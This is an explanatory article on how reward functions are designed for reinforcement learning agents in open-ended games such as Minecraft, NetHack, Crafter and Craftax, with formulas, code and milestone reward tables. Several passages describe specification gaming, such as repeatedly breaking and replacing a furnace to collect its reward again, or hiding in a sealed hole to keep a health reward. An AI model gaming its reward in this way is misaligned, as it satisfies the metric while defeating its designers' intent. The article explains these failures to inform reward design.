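# How reinforcement learning agents get a reward signal in open-ended games that have no fixed win condition

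## What a reward is, and why Minecraft does not supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a real machine, and after each action it receives a single number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In chess or Pac-Man, the choice of reward is fairly obvious because the game has a winner or a score. Minecraft has neither, so anyone training an agent there must first decide what to reward and write that decision as code.

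### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is everything about it that affects what can happen next. In Minecraft, that includes the position of every nearby block and creature and the player's inventory. The agent receives a description of the state, usually an incomplete one, and picks an action, such as stepping forward or swinging an axe. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives the reward for that step. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. In current systems, it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the game, from a start state until the agent dies, succeeds or reaches a time limit.

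A large reward now can be a bad bargain if it costs more later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher picks. If an episode has three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return from the start is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 5.05$. A policy that receives a reward of 3 on the first step and nothing afterwards has a return of 3, so it is worse even though its first reward was higher.

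In a game that can go on forever, the undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, and two infinite returns give no basis for preferring one policy to another. Discounting with $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite if rewards are of limited size, but it also gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its value. Minecraft runs at twenty steps a second, so a hundred steps is five seconds of play.

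The way a reward changes a policy is easiest to follow when the agent faces the same single choice over and over. It keeps a preference $H(a)$ for each action $a$, and the higher the preference, the higher the probability $\pi(a)$ of taking that action. After it takes action $A$ and receives reward $R$, it updates the preference:

$$H(A) \leftarrow H(A) + \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,(1 - \pi(A))$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average of the earlier rewards and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A reward above the average makes the action more probable, and a reward below it makes the action less probable. Agents that play whole games typically use a return in place of the single reward and adjust millions of network weights instead of a short list of preferences, but the update has the same form. If $R$ is zero on every step, $\bar{R}$ is also zero, so every update is zero and the preferences never change. Under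 this rule, an agent in Minecraft with no reward code could take a billion actions and still have the policy it started with.

### Chess, Atari and Minecraft

For chess, the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Researchers have to set these numbers themselves, because chess does not come with a reward, but the rules leave them very little to decide. They have good reason not to add rewards for capturing pieces, since an agent might then learn to capture many pieces and lose the game. Atari games are even easier in one respect, because their designers already decided how many points to give for things like shooting an alien. The reward for a step can be the increase in the on-screen score since the previous step.

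Minecraft's makers write on its official website that the game "has no set goal". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *MINEDOJO*, a large collection of Minecraft tasks and tools for training agents. They argue that the game suits research on agents that can pursue many different goals because it "defines no specific reward to maximize". The lack of a built-in reward also means that somebody has to supply every one of those goals.

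Minecraft's world consists of cubes of materials such as dirt, stone, wood and ore, and the game generates a new landscape for each new world. The player breaks blocks, carries them in an inventory, and places them elsewhere or combines them into new items, which is called crafting. Tools come in a fairly strict order. Hitting a tree for about three seconds yields a log. Logs make planks, and planks make sticks and a crafting table, where the player can build a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone, which is used to make a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe breaks iron ore, and a furnace turns the ore into iron for an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe.

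Researchers call an order like this a technology tree, and milestone lists for agents usually follow it. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that plays through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person, and they timed skilled human players for comparison. The median player needed 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes (about 2,790 actions) to make stone tools. Diamond tools took more than 20 minutes (about 24,000 actions).

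In Survival mode, the one that most concerns reward design, the player can also die. Attacks, falls, fire, drowning and starvation all drain a health bar, and a separate hunger bar runs down unless the player eats. A full day and night last 20 minutes, and monsters appear in the dark. None of this amounts to losing in the chess sense. A player who dies drops the inventory on the spot, reappears at the starting point or the last bed, and has five minutes to run back and pick everything up. The world carries on as it was. (An optional Hardcore mode does make death permanent.)

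Minecraft does track two things that look like scores. Players earn experience points for killing monsters, mining, smelting, cooking and breeding animals, but they spend those points on enchanting their tools, so the total works more like money. The game also has a list of achievements, which players can ignore. Either becomes a reward only if a researcher chooses to use it as one.

### The Ender Dragon and other endings

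Minecraft has a final boss and closing credits, which could be seen as a win condition. To reach the boss, a player travels to the Nether, a hell-like second dimension, collects rods from one kind of monster and pearls from another, and crafts them into eyes that lead to an underground stronghold. The eyes activate a portal there to the End, a third dimension where the Ender Dragon lives. Killing the dragon opens an exit, and stepping through it starts the credits and a long poem.

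Then the player reappears in the ordinary world and can go on playing indefinitely. The rules don't direct players to the dragon, and there is no penalty for spending a thousand hours building castles instead. Markus Persson, who created the game, called the End "totally just tacked on", Kotaku Australia reported. Speedrunners treat beating the dragon as the finish line, and an AI team has beaten it too, but in both cases people outside the game chose that goal. Rewarding only the dragon's defeat would also be close to useless for a beginner, because an agent that never gets near the End would receive zero reward on every step, with the result given by the update rule above.

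Four other games show particular reward mechanisms more clearly than Minecraft does. Crafter is a small two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft with 22 listed achievements, simple enough for quick experiments. Craftax is a much faster rewrite of Crafter with extra dungeon floors, monsters and magic. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game, drawn in text characters, in which the player must fetch an amulet from the depths, carry it out and offer it to a god. Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player collects eight badges and then fights the region's champion. NetHack and Pokémon Red have real endings, but reaching them takes so many correct decisions that an untrained agent, pressing buttons roughly at random, never does.

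### What the game records, what the agent observes, and what it earns

The game's own records, the agent's view of the game and the reward are separate pieces of data. Researchers choose the agent's view and the reward.

A tree-chopping task from MineRL, a library of Minecraft environments for training agents, shows that the reward is separate from both the game state and what the agent observes. According to MineRL's *General Information* page, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns +1 for each log it collects, and the episode ends at 64 logs. When the agent collects its twelfth log, the game engine changes the log count in the inventory from 11 to 12. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, without the log count as a separate input. The reward is 1 because somebody wrote code that gives +1 for each new log. If that person had written −1 instead, the inventory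 and the image at that moment would be the same, but training would push the agent to leave trees alone.

What the agent observes varies between projects. The agent that Baker and colleagues trained works from the screen image. The documentation for MineDojo, the software from Fan and colleagues, lists nine parts to an observation, including the inventory, the surrounding blocks, life statistics and the source of any damage. The reward code can also read facts from the game engine that never reach the agent. This is convenient for the researcher, but it means the agent sometimes receives a reward that nothing in its observations explains.

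### Where the reward code sits in Project Malmo

Project Malmo is a good place to look at this code because it separates and labels each part. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues presented it in 2016 in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*. Malmo is a Minecraft modification, or mod, that lets an outside program play the game. A component that Microsoft calls the agent host passes messages between the researcher's program and the mod.

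For each experiment the researcher writes a mission file, a text file in the XML format. Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation* defines a mission as having a description, a starting point and "some kind of scoring system". The vagueness is fair enough, because the scoring system is whatever the researcher puts in the file. The part that concerns the agent is a list of handlers, small modules that each do one job. Here is a short example that follows Microsoft's format, with invented numbers:

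```xml
<AgentHandlers>
  <VideoProducer>
    <Width>320</Width>
    <Height>240</Height>
  </VideoProducer>
  <ObservationFromFullInventory/>
  <ContinuousMovementCommands/>
  <RewardForCollectingItem>
    <Item type="diamond" reward="10"/>
  </RewardForCollectingItem>
  <RewardForMissionEnd rewardForDeath="-1">
    <Reward description="out of time" reward="0"/>
  </RewardForMissionEnd>
  <AgentQuitFromTimeUp timeLimitMs="600000"
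                       description="out of time"/>
</AgentHandlers>
```

The first two handlers send the agent a video image and the contents of its inventory, and the third lets it move. The reward handlers give 10 for a diamond and −1 for dying. The last handler ends the mission after ten minutes. Changing "diamond" to "dirt" doesn't affect how Minecraft runs, but the agent learns to dig up dirt instead. The file is still valid without the two reward handlers, since Microsoft's format makes every handler optional. The agent can still see and act, but it gets no reward to learn from.

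While a mission runs, the agent's program can request the current state of the world from Malmo. According to Microsoft's documentation, this state contains separate time-stamped lists of video frames, observations and rewards. Similarly, MineRL's *Agent Handlers* page groups "what gives the agent reward" with settings such as the agent's starting items and health.

Microsoft's Malmo format has ten reward handlers, covering events such as touching a kind of block, reaching a position, discarding an item or catching an animal. Even a simple handler requires the designer to make choices. The one for touching a block can give its reward only once, once per block, once per time span, or constantly. Under the constant rule, an agent can keep collecting reward by staying in contact with a rewarded block.

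When no existing handler fits, a researcher can write a new one. Microsoft's tutorial uses a building task as its example. The researcher first adds the new reward type to the list of elements that a mission file may contain, as described in Microsoft's *Mission Structure* page, and then writes Java code that compares the agent's building with a model building, position by position. The same code can give the reward after each block or all at once when the mission ends. Giving it only at the end makes the reward sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every step, even though the task is the same.

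The tutorial's Java listing also appears to contain a mistake. One function should count how many blocks already match at the start, in case the agent begins with a partly finished building. But it compares the block at one position with the coordinates of the other position, not with the block there. A block never equals a set of coordinates, so the count stays at zero. An agent that begins with 80% of the building in place would start with a credit of 0 instead of the intended 0.8. Minecraft would not report an error, and training would continue with the wrong number.

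Fan and colleagues go further than Malmo by separating the reward from the test of success. Each of their 1,581 "programmatic" tasks has a function that reads the state of the world and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. An optional second function outputs a graded reward during the task, but they wrote one for only a small subset of the tasks because good ones take so much work. Another 1,560 "creative" tasks have neither function. For example, one task is to build a haunted house with a zombie inside, but Minecraft's inventory and statistics don't record whether a house is haunted.

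## Rewards for reaching states the designer has chosen

The most direct way to supply a reward is to choose a state that the agent should reach, such as holding a diamond in Minecraft, and write code that rewards the agent for reaching it. The code for a diamond is short because Minecraft's engine keeps an exact count of every item the player carries. An untrained agent never reaches the diamond, so researchers have added rewards for easier items along the way. They have disagreed widely about how much each item should be worth.

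### Turning a goal into code

A goal in code usually has four parts: a test that returns true or false, an amount of reward, a limit on repeats, and a rule for ending the episode. Here is a simplified version for a diamond, in the programming language Python:

```python
def diamond_reward(inventory, rewarded):
    if inventory["diamond"] >= 1 and "diamond" not in rewarded:
        rewarded.add("diamond")
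        return 1024, True    # reward for this step; end the episode
    return 0, False
```

The training program runs this function after every step. The set `rewarded` starts each episode empty and records which items have already earned a reward. The test stays true for as long as the agent carries the diamond, so with neither the limit nor the ending rule, the agent would receive a reward of 1,024 twenty times a second for standing still.

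Researchers rarely have to write these rewards from scratch. MineRL has one handler that gives a reward every time the agent collects a listed item, and another that gives it only once. Separate handlers end the episode when the agent possesses or crafts a particular item.

The limit on repeated rewards is easy to get wrong. In *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a post on the forum for MineRL's diamond-mining competition, a user reported that version 0.2.4 gave the reward every time the number of furnaces or logs in the inventory went from 0 to 1, when it should have done so only the first time in each episode. An agent could therefore place its furnace, break it, pick it up and earn another 32, and doing this 32 times would earn 1,024, the same reward as for a diamond.

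The rule for ending an episode also affects what the agent learns. MiniHack is a toolkit for building small tasks out of NetHack, and its *reward manager* code stores a reward with each event, along with settings for whether the event can repeat and how it affects the end of the episode. In an example on MiniHack's *Reward Function* page, the agent earns 1 for eating an apple or 2 for wielding a dagger, and either one ends the episode. Standing on a sink gives a reward of −1 but doesn't end the episode. An agent that eats the apple can no longer earn the reward for the dagger. At a discount factor of 0.99, eating the apple gives the higher return only if the dagger is at least 69 steps further away, because $2 \times 0.99^n$ first drops below 1 at $n = 69$.

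The test often covers only part of what the designer wants. MineRL's tutorial *Creating A Custom Environment* builds a task around a popular stunt in which a falling player survives by pouring out a bucket of water just before landing. The agent starts on a platform high in the air with a water bucket and a diamond pickaxe. It earns 50 the first time it touches a gold block on the ground and another 50 when the mission ends, either because it has mined the block or because it has used up 8,000 steps. The episode counts as a success if the rewards total at least 100. The code doesn't check whether the agent used the water. The designer relies on the platform being so high that an agent that lands without water dies.

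### One reward for one goal

The simplest design gives a single reward at the end. In MineRL's Navigate task, the agent has to find a diamond block about 64 metres from its starting point, using a compass that points near the block. The agent receives a reward of 100 when it reaches the block, which ends the episode, and zero before that.

MineRL also has a "dense" version of Navigate, which adds a reward on every step for how much closer the agent has come, or a penalty for how much further away. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a distant goal. If $d_t$ is the distance to the block at step $t$ and $k$ is the reward per metre, the added rewards over $T$ steps sum to

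$$k\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{t-1}-d_t) = k\,(d_0 - d_T)$$

because all the distances in between cancel. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that walks ten metres towards the block and ten metres back has gained nothing, so pacing up and down is no use to it. A detour around a cliff does cost reward at first, though, even if it is the only way through.

Most goals in Minecraft have no distance to measure. MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite* page lists 895 Harvest tasks, such as collecting wool, and 471 Combat tasks, such as killing a zombie. Both groups give a reward only on success. MineDojo's Harvest code tests for success by comparing the inventory with a list of item names and quantities. Designers can keep such a test and make the task easier by changing the starting conditions. For example, the wool task has four versions, in which the agent starts with shears, with a sheep nearby, with both or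 with neither. An agent with both only has to recognise the sheep, walk up to it and shear it, while an agent with neither first has to make shears and find a sheep.

MineDojo also has 213 Tech Tree tasks, in which the agent must make and use a particular tool or piece of armour. The agent earns 1 for obtaining the item and 10 for using it, and only using it counts as success. A much longer task is to defeat the Ender Dragon. Its time limit is 115,200 steps, based on an estimate that people need about eight hours, at four actions a second.

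In Minecraft, a reward given only for finding a diamond is too rare for an untrained agent to learn from. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes finding one by naive random exploration as "practically impossible". Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting a diamond takes twelve stages and that an untrained agent completes each stage it reaches with probability 0.1. It would find a diamond in one episode out of $10^{12}$. If the first stage has its own reward, the agent receives that reward in one episode out of ten, which is enough to learn from. Once it completes the first stage 90% of the time, it completes the second in 9% of episodes instead of 1%, and can start learning that one too.

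A milestone reward is given the first time an agent reaches a listed item or event. MineRL's diamond-mining competition included milestones from the start because the task was difficult, according to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019). Milestones help only if the agent can reach the first one, which depends on the controls. With the mouse and keyboard controls that Baker and colleagues used, cutting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even if the agent is already facing the tree. If a random policy attacks on half of its steps, its chance of doing this is $1/2^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Baker and colleagues overcame this by first training the agent to imitate videos of human players.

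### Three lists of milestones

The table below compares the rewards in three projects. ObtainDiamond was the main task of the MineRL competitions held from 2019 to 2021. Dreamer is a general learning algorithm that trains a model to predict what will happen in its environment and practises on the predictions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues applied it to Minecraft in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), rewarding nearly the same milestones as the competition but in different amounts. The list for VPT (Video PreTraining), by Baker and colleagues, continues one item past the diamond, to the diamond pickaxe.

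| Item | ObtainDiamond, first time only | Dreamer, first time only | VPT, reward per item × number rewarded | VPT, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1/8 × 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1 | 1/20 × 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1 | 1/16 × 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1 | 1/11 × 11 | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
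| Coal | – | – | 2/5 × 5 | 2 |
| Torch | – | – | 1/8 × 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 1 | 4/3 × 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 1 | 4/3 × 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 1 | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1 | 8/3 × 3, then no limit | 8 |
| Diamond pickaxe | – | – | 8 × 1, then no limit | 8 |
| One complete pass | 1,571 | 12 | | 40 |

According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each milestone in the competition is worth twice the one before it, except the diamond, which is worth four times as much as the iron pickaxe. The list doesn't quite follow this rule, since sticks and the crafting table are both worth 4, and the furnace and stone pickaxe are both worth 32. The diamond makes up about 65% of the total reward, and an agent that collects every other item earns 547.

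These amounts also decided the ranking, because the organisers scored each entry by its average return over 100 episodes. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers wanted agents that came closer to a diamond to rank above agents that reliably collected the early items. Their stated aim was to prevent specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward as written without doing what its designer intended.

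The amount given for each item can change which agent wins a competition. For example, suppose one agent always gets as far as the stone pickaxe and no further, while another completes the whole list in one episode out of ten and earns nothing in the rest. Under the competition's rewards, the first agent averages 99 and the second 157. Under Dreamer's rewards, they average 8 and 1.2, and under VPT's, 8 and 4. During training, an agent seldom has to choose between these two outcomes, since it needs a stone pickaxe on the way to a diamond anyway.

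Hafner and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each item so that the return would be easy to read. Dreamer's average return of 9.1 means it collected about nine of the twelve items per episode. (They also added 0.01 for each heart of health regained and subtracted 0.01 for each heart lost, without testing whether this helped.) A competition score is harder to interpret. The best entry in the 2021 track that allowed any method scored 645.55, with diamonds in 21 of its 100 episodes. Those diamonds account for about 215 points, and the other items for about 430 of a possible 547.

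The team behind that entry trained its agent with a more elaborate reward than the competition's, designed to help the agent learn which items depend on which others. The organisers then scored the result with the standard list. The rules of the stricter research track prohibited reward shaping, so that teams could not write their knowledge of Minecraft into the reward. The best score in that track was 76.97, less than an agent would earn by reaching the stone pickaxe every time.

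### First-time rewards and the end of the episode

A reward given only the first time an agent reaches a state depends on the past, which may not be visible on the screen. An agent looking at a tree cannot tell from the image whether it has already collected a log and used it up, in which case the next log will earn no reward. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave Dreamer, as an input, the largest number of each item it had held since the episode began. Similarly, a team in the competition's research track added the current reward to its agent's input to help the agent distinguish between stages.

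First-time rewards also leave some necessary steps unrewarded. In ObtainDiamond and in Dreamer's version, only the first log earns a reward, but the agent needs several logs to make everything on the list. It has to learn to cut the others because of what they make possible later. MineRL's dense version of ObtainDiamond rewards every log, plank and stone. But each block of cobblestone is worth 16, so 64 of them earn as much as a diamond and are far easier to find.

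Under the published rules for ObtainDiamond, an episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 steps (15 minutes). When Hafner and colleagues had people play the task, they discovered that the episode actually ended when the player broke a block of diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond fell to the ground instead of going straight into the inventory, and the episode ended before the player could pick it up and receive the reward. Hafner and colleagues stopped ending episodes at the diamond and let them run until death or 36,000 steps.

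According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the organisers of the 2022 competition extended the goal of the introductory track by one step, adding a reward of 2,048 for crafting a diamond shovel. They scored each agent by its best episode out of 20 instead of its average, so an agent that made the shovel once could tie with one that made it every time. This scoring is poorly suited to picking the most reliable agent, but the track was meant to introduce new users to the software.

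### How Baker and colleagues chose VPT's rewards

Baker and colleagues set their agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They built the list of rewards by working backwards through the technology tree, from the diamond pickaxe to its three diamonds and two sticks, then to the iron pickaxe for mining the diamonds, and so on down to logs.

They also estimated how many of each item a human player would gather along the way, and rewarded the agent for up to that number. For cobblestone, the limit was eleven blocks, because a player needs eight for a furnace and three for a stone pickaxe.

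The designers also rewarded items that the agent could do without. Coal is used to smelt iron and make torches, which light up caves and keep monsters from appearing. Crafting everything on the list takes five logs, but the designers rewarded up to eight, because spare logs can serve as fuel or become sticks or another crafting table.

To set the amounts, they sorted the items into four tiers according to how late a player usually gets them. Wooden and stone items have a base reward of 1, items that require coal 2, items that require iron 4, and diamond items 8. The reward for a single item is its base reward divided by the number rewarded:

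$$\text{reward per item} = \frac{\text{base reward of the tier}}{\text{number rewarded}}$$

Iron ore has a base reward of 4 and a limit of three, so the agent earns 4/3 for each block. Torches have a base reward of 2 and a limit of sixteen, so the agent earns 1/8 for each one.

The division keeps items collected in bulk from earning far more than single items. Without it, twenty planks would earn 20 and the crafting table only 1. Baker and colleagues were concerned that the agent would concentrate on planks at the expense of the crafting table, which is made from them. With the division, each plank earns 0.05, so the four planks needed for a crafting table earn 0.2, and the table earns 1.

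One complete pass through the list then adds up as follows:

$$\underbrace{8 \times 1}_{\text{wood and stone}} + \underbrace{2 \times 2}_{\text{coal and torches}} + \underbrace{3 \times 4}_{\text{iron}} + \underbrace{8}_{\text{three diamonds}} + \underbrace{8}_{\text{diamond pickaxe}} = 40$$

The agent can earn more than 40, because Baker and colleagues put no limit on how many diamonds or diamond pickaxes earn a reward. They wanted it to keep mining after making its first diamond pickaxe. Each additional set of three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe earns another 16, while extra crafting tables and furnaces earn nothing.

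### What the designer has already decided

A list like this contains a lot of human knowledge about Minecraft. It lays out a route to the diamond, though without instructions for steps such as cutting down a tree or finding iron. An agent can also mine diamonds with an iron pickaxe taken from a village chest, since these chests sometimes contain iron tools. But an agent that skips smelting this way misses the rewards for iron ore and ingots, so under all three lists it earns less than an agent that takes the usual route to the same diamond.

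The reward amounts set the value of each item relative to the others. In VPT's list, a full set of sixteen torches earns 2, twice as much as the stone pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to mine iron and can manage without torches. Discounting changes these relative values according to how long each item takes to reach. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for about 0.37 of its value. A diamond that far away is therefore worth $8/3 \times 0.37 \approx 0.98$, slightly less than a crafting table that the agent can make immediately.

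It is hard to say how much the exact amounts matter. Baker and colleagues gave every item the same base reward in preliminary experiments, but they also used different training settings, so a comparison with the main experiments would not isolate the effect of the tiers. Comparing the three projects has the same problem, because their agents differ in controls, training methods and time limits. For example, Hafner and colleagues made blocks break faster than in the normal game because an agent that picks actions partly at random has trouble holding down a key.

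Some of the guesses about what would be useful were wrong. Baker and colleagues report that the trained agent rarely collected the extra logs, placed torches or used coal for smelting. It sometimes burned old wooden pickaxes it no longer needed as fuel instead. The researchers had based the list on what people would expect to be useful, and did not revise it to fit what the agent did.

This may be partly because the reward was for gathering these items. A torch in the inventory earns the same 1/8 as a torch on a cave wall, but it doesn't light anything. MineDojo's Tech Tree tasks deal with this problem by giving most of the reward for using the item. That would be harder for torches, because the code would have to distinguish a useful torch in a dark cave from a useless one stuck in the ground at noon.

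### Goals that are hard to test

For some goals, nobody has a good test. Baker and colleagues give "Let's build a house" as an example of a task that is hard to specify with a reward function. People understand the instruction easily, and the researchers paid players to build a basic house in ten minutes, mainly from wood, sand and dirt, then used the recordings as training data.

The test could start by checking whether the agent is in an enclosed space. The code would search outwards from the agent's position through every connected block of air, and if it ran out of air after a few hundred blocks, it would count the space as enclosed. But a sealed hole in the ground would pass this test, and a cottage with an open doorway would fail. Requiring wooden walls would rule out the hole, but it would also rule out stone houses, and a plain wooden box would still pass. Each new condition changes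 the definition, but the agent can still look for the easiest way to satisfy it.

Comparing the building with a model, as in Malmo's tutorial, avoids these problems. But it rewards the agent for copying one particular house, so every other design counts as a mistake.

Fan and colleagues built both programmatic and creative tasks into MineDojo. Both kinds come with a description of the goal in English, a starting situation and, in most cases, advice on how to reach the goal. The software can check whether the agent has completed a programmatic task, but not a creative one.

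Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of the creative tasks themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated another 302 with the language model GPT-3. The tasks include making a football stadium, racing on a pig and growing a cactus up to the sky. Some look at least partly testable, since code could measure the height of a cactus and the game engine registers whether a player is riding a pig. Whether a task is classed as creative or programmatic therefore depends partly on how much effort someone is willing to put into a test. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that programmatic tasks tend to be narrower and less open-ended.

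MineDojo's creative tasks run in the same software as its other tasks, so they still need a reward function. In the code, that function always returns 0, and the test for success always returns false. An agent that builds an excellent haunted house therefore receives the same reward as one that stands still for the whole episode.

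## Rewards from health, survival and progress counts

Games with no win condition still track many measures of how a player is doing. Minecraft tracks health, hunger and experience points, NetHack keeps a score, and Crafter has a list of achievements. A researcher can turn any of these into a reward with a line or two of code. The agent is then rewarded for surviving or exploring, even if nobody has set a goal such as obtaining a diamond. But each measure covers only part of playing well, and training pushes the agent towards that part.

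### From a count to a reward

Most designs reward the change in a count from one step to the next. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last counts, as with the distance in MineRL's Navigate task. When a count only goes up, such as the number of map squares the agent has seen, the agent earns the final total. Health can fall and recover, so an agent that loses five points to a zombie and then regains them earns no net reward from health.

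If the reward is instead the agent's level of health at each step, an agent at full health earns the maximum for every step it stays that way, so it can earn a high reward by hiding in a sealed hole in the ground.

Designers can also reward increases in a count and ignore decreases. This matters for Minecraft's experience points, which players spend. If the reward follows the total in both directions, enchanting a pickaxe lowers the agent's reward, so training discourages the agent from spending points.

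| Count | What earns the reward | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Avoiding injury, healing | Doing anything useful while healthy |
| Hunger or nutrition | Finding food and eating it | Saving food for later |
| Time alive | Staying out of danger | Any use of the time |
| Ground explored | Reaching unseen places | Using what is there, or coming home |
| Depth | Going down | Being strong enough to live there; in NetHack, the climb back out |
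| Experience points | In Minecraft, killing, mining, smelting, breeding animals | Building, and spending the points well |
| Score | Whatever the game's makers gave points for | Progress that earns few points |
| Achievements | Doing each listed thing once | Doing it again, and anything not on the list |

### Food, gold, map squares and score in NetHack

In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained agents using several counts as rewards in the same game, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Each agent trained for a billion steps with one of four starting characters. In every task, the agent loses 0.001 reward when its action doesn't advance the game's clock, for example when it walks into a wall or opens a menu.

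In the Eat task, the reward is the increase in nutrition. The monk and the tourist start with food in their packs, and an agent can earn reward early by eating all of it at once, at some risk of choking to death. The valkyrie and the wizard have to hunt for food, which the agents were slow to learn. The valkyrie learned this more sustainable way to eat and lived longest, averaging 1,713 time steps against the tourist's 423.

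The Gold task rewards the amount of gold collected. Monks trained on it reached dungeon level 4.2 on average, since deeper levels hold more gold. The Scout task gives +1 for each newly uncovered square of the map. Monks trained on it went about as deep as monks trained on the score (level 5.3 against 5.4), but with half the score and a lower experience level. Küttler and colleagues suggest that these agents avoided fights. This is a sensible way to explore because NetHack generates tougher monsters for more experienced characters, and human players sometimes delay levelling up for the same reason. However, the scouting monks survived for 838 time steps on average, fewer than the 932 for monks trained on the score.

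The reward in the Score task is the increase in NetHack's own score since the previous step. Early in the game, most of the score comes from killing monsters and reaching new dungeon levels. Gold and knowledge about potions, scrolls and wands also count. For training, Küttler and colleagues convert each reward $r$ to $\tanh(r/100)$, which is never more than 1. A gain of 50 points becomes 0.46, 300 becomes 0.995, and 1,000 becomes 1.00. This stops a single lucky event from outweighing everything else the agent has learned, but it leaves the agent with almost no reason to prefer 1,000 points to 300.

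The trained monks averaged 748 points and the tourists 11. Players who finished the game scored from the low hundreds of thousands to the tens of millions, and experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Küttler and colleagues recommended the score as a measure of early progress but doubted that maximising it would be enough to finish the game. Researchers still train on it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, uses the change in score as the reward, and makes up for the mismatch between score and progress by reporting a separate measure of progress based on records of human games.

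### Crafter's achievements and health points

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) defines the reward in Crafter as +1 the first time in an episode that the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements, −0.1 for every health point lost and +0.1 for every health point regained. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

The player starts with the maximum of nine health points. Because of the cancellation described above, an agent that dies loses exactly 0.9 from the health part of the reward, whether it dies after 100 steps or 9,000. An agent that survives to the time limit loses between 0 and 0.8. Researchers can therefore find the number of achievements by rounding the return up to a whole number. The penalty for dying is smaller than the reward for one achievement, but dying also prevents the agent from unlocking more.

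Hunger, thirst and tiredness have no rewards of their own. Each has a level that falls over time, and the player starts losing health once any of them reaches zero. Eating a cow and drinking water are achievements, but each earns a reward only the first time in an episode. The agent has to learn to keep eating because hunger reduces its health and eventually prevents it from unlocking its remaining achievements.

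Hafner doesn't use the return as the main measure of how well an agent plays. The Crafter score is a geometric mean of success rates:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$. The logarithm gives more weight to progress on rare achievements. If an agent goes from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes, the sum rises by $\ln 2 - \ln 1 \approx 0.69$. If it goes from collecting wood in 90% of episodes to 95%, the sum rises by only $\ln 96 - \ln 91 \approx 0.05$. The average return, by contrast, rises by 0.01 for the diamonds and 0.05 for the wood.

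Agents train on the reward but researchers judge them on the score, and the two can rank agents differently. In Hafner's tests, each with a million steps of training, the standard algorithm Rainbow had a higher return than PPO, another algorithm (5.0 against 4.2), but a lower score (4.3% against 4.6%). This is a weak example because the differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs. Hafner also warns that an agent can raise its reward by mastering easy achievements and ignoring hard ones. Human experts had a return of 14.3 and a score of 50.5%. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of tools for training agents in the game, still used both measures.

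Hafner also trained one agent, an earlier version of Dreamer, for 50 million steps. It learned to hide in caves at night, and to dig its own and close the entrance with stones. It sometimes planted saplings, defended them and ate the fruit. There is no achievement for building a shelter, but zombies are more common at night and reduce the agent's health. Placing a stone takes a single action and is itself an achievement, so the agent already had a reason to practise it.

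### Craftax's tiers

Craftax keeps the same rules for health and first-time achievements but has a longer list of achievements. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as 65 in its text, but its full list has 67, and their rewards add up to the maximum of 226 used for scoring.

| Tier | Achievements | Reward for each | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | Collect wood, make an iron pickaxe |
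| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | Enter the dungeon, find a bow |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | Enter the sewers, learn a fireball spell |
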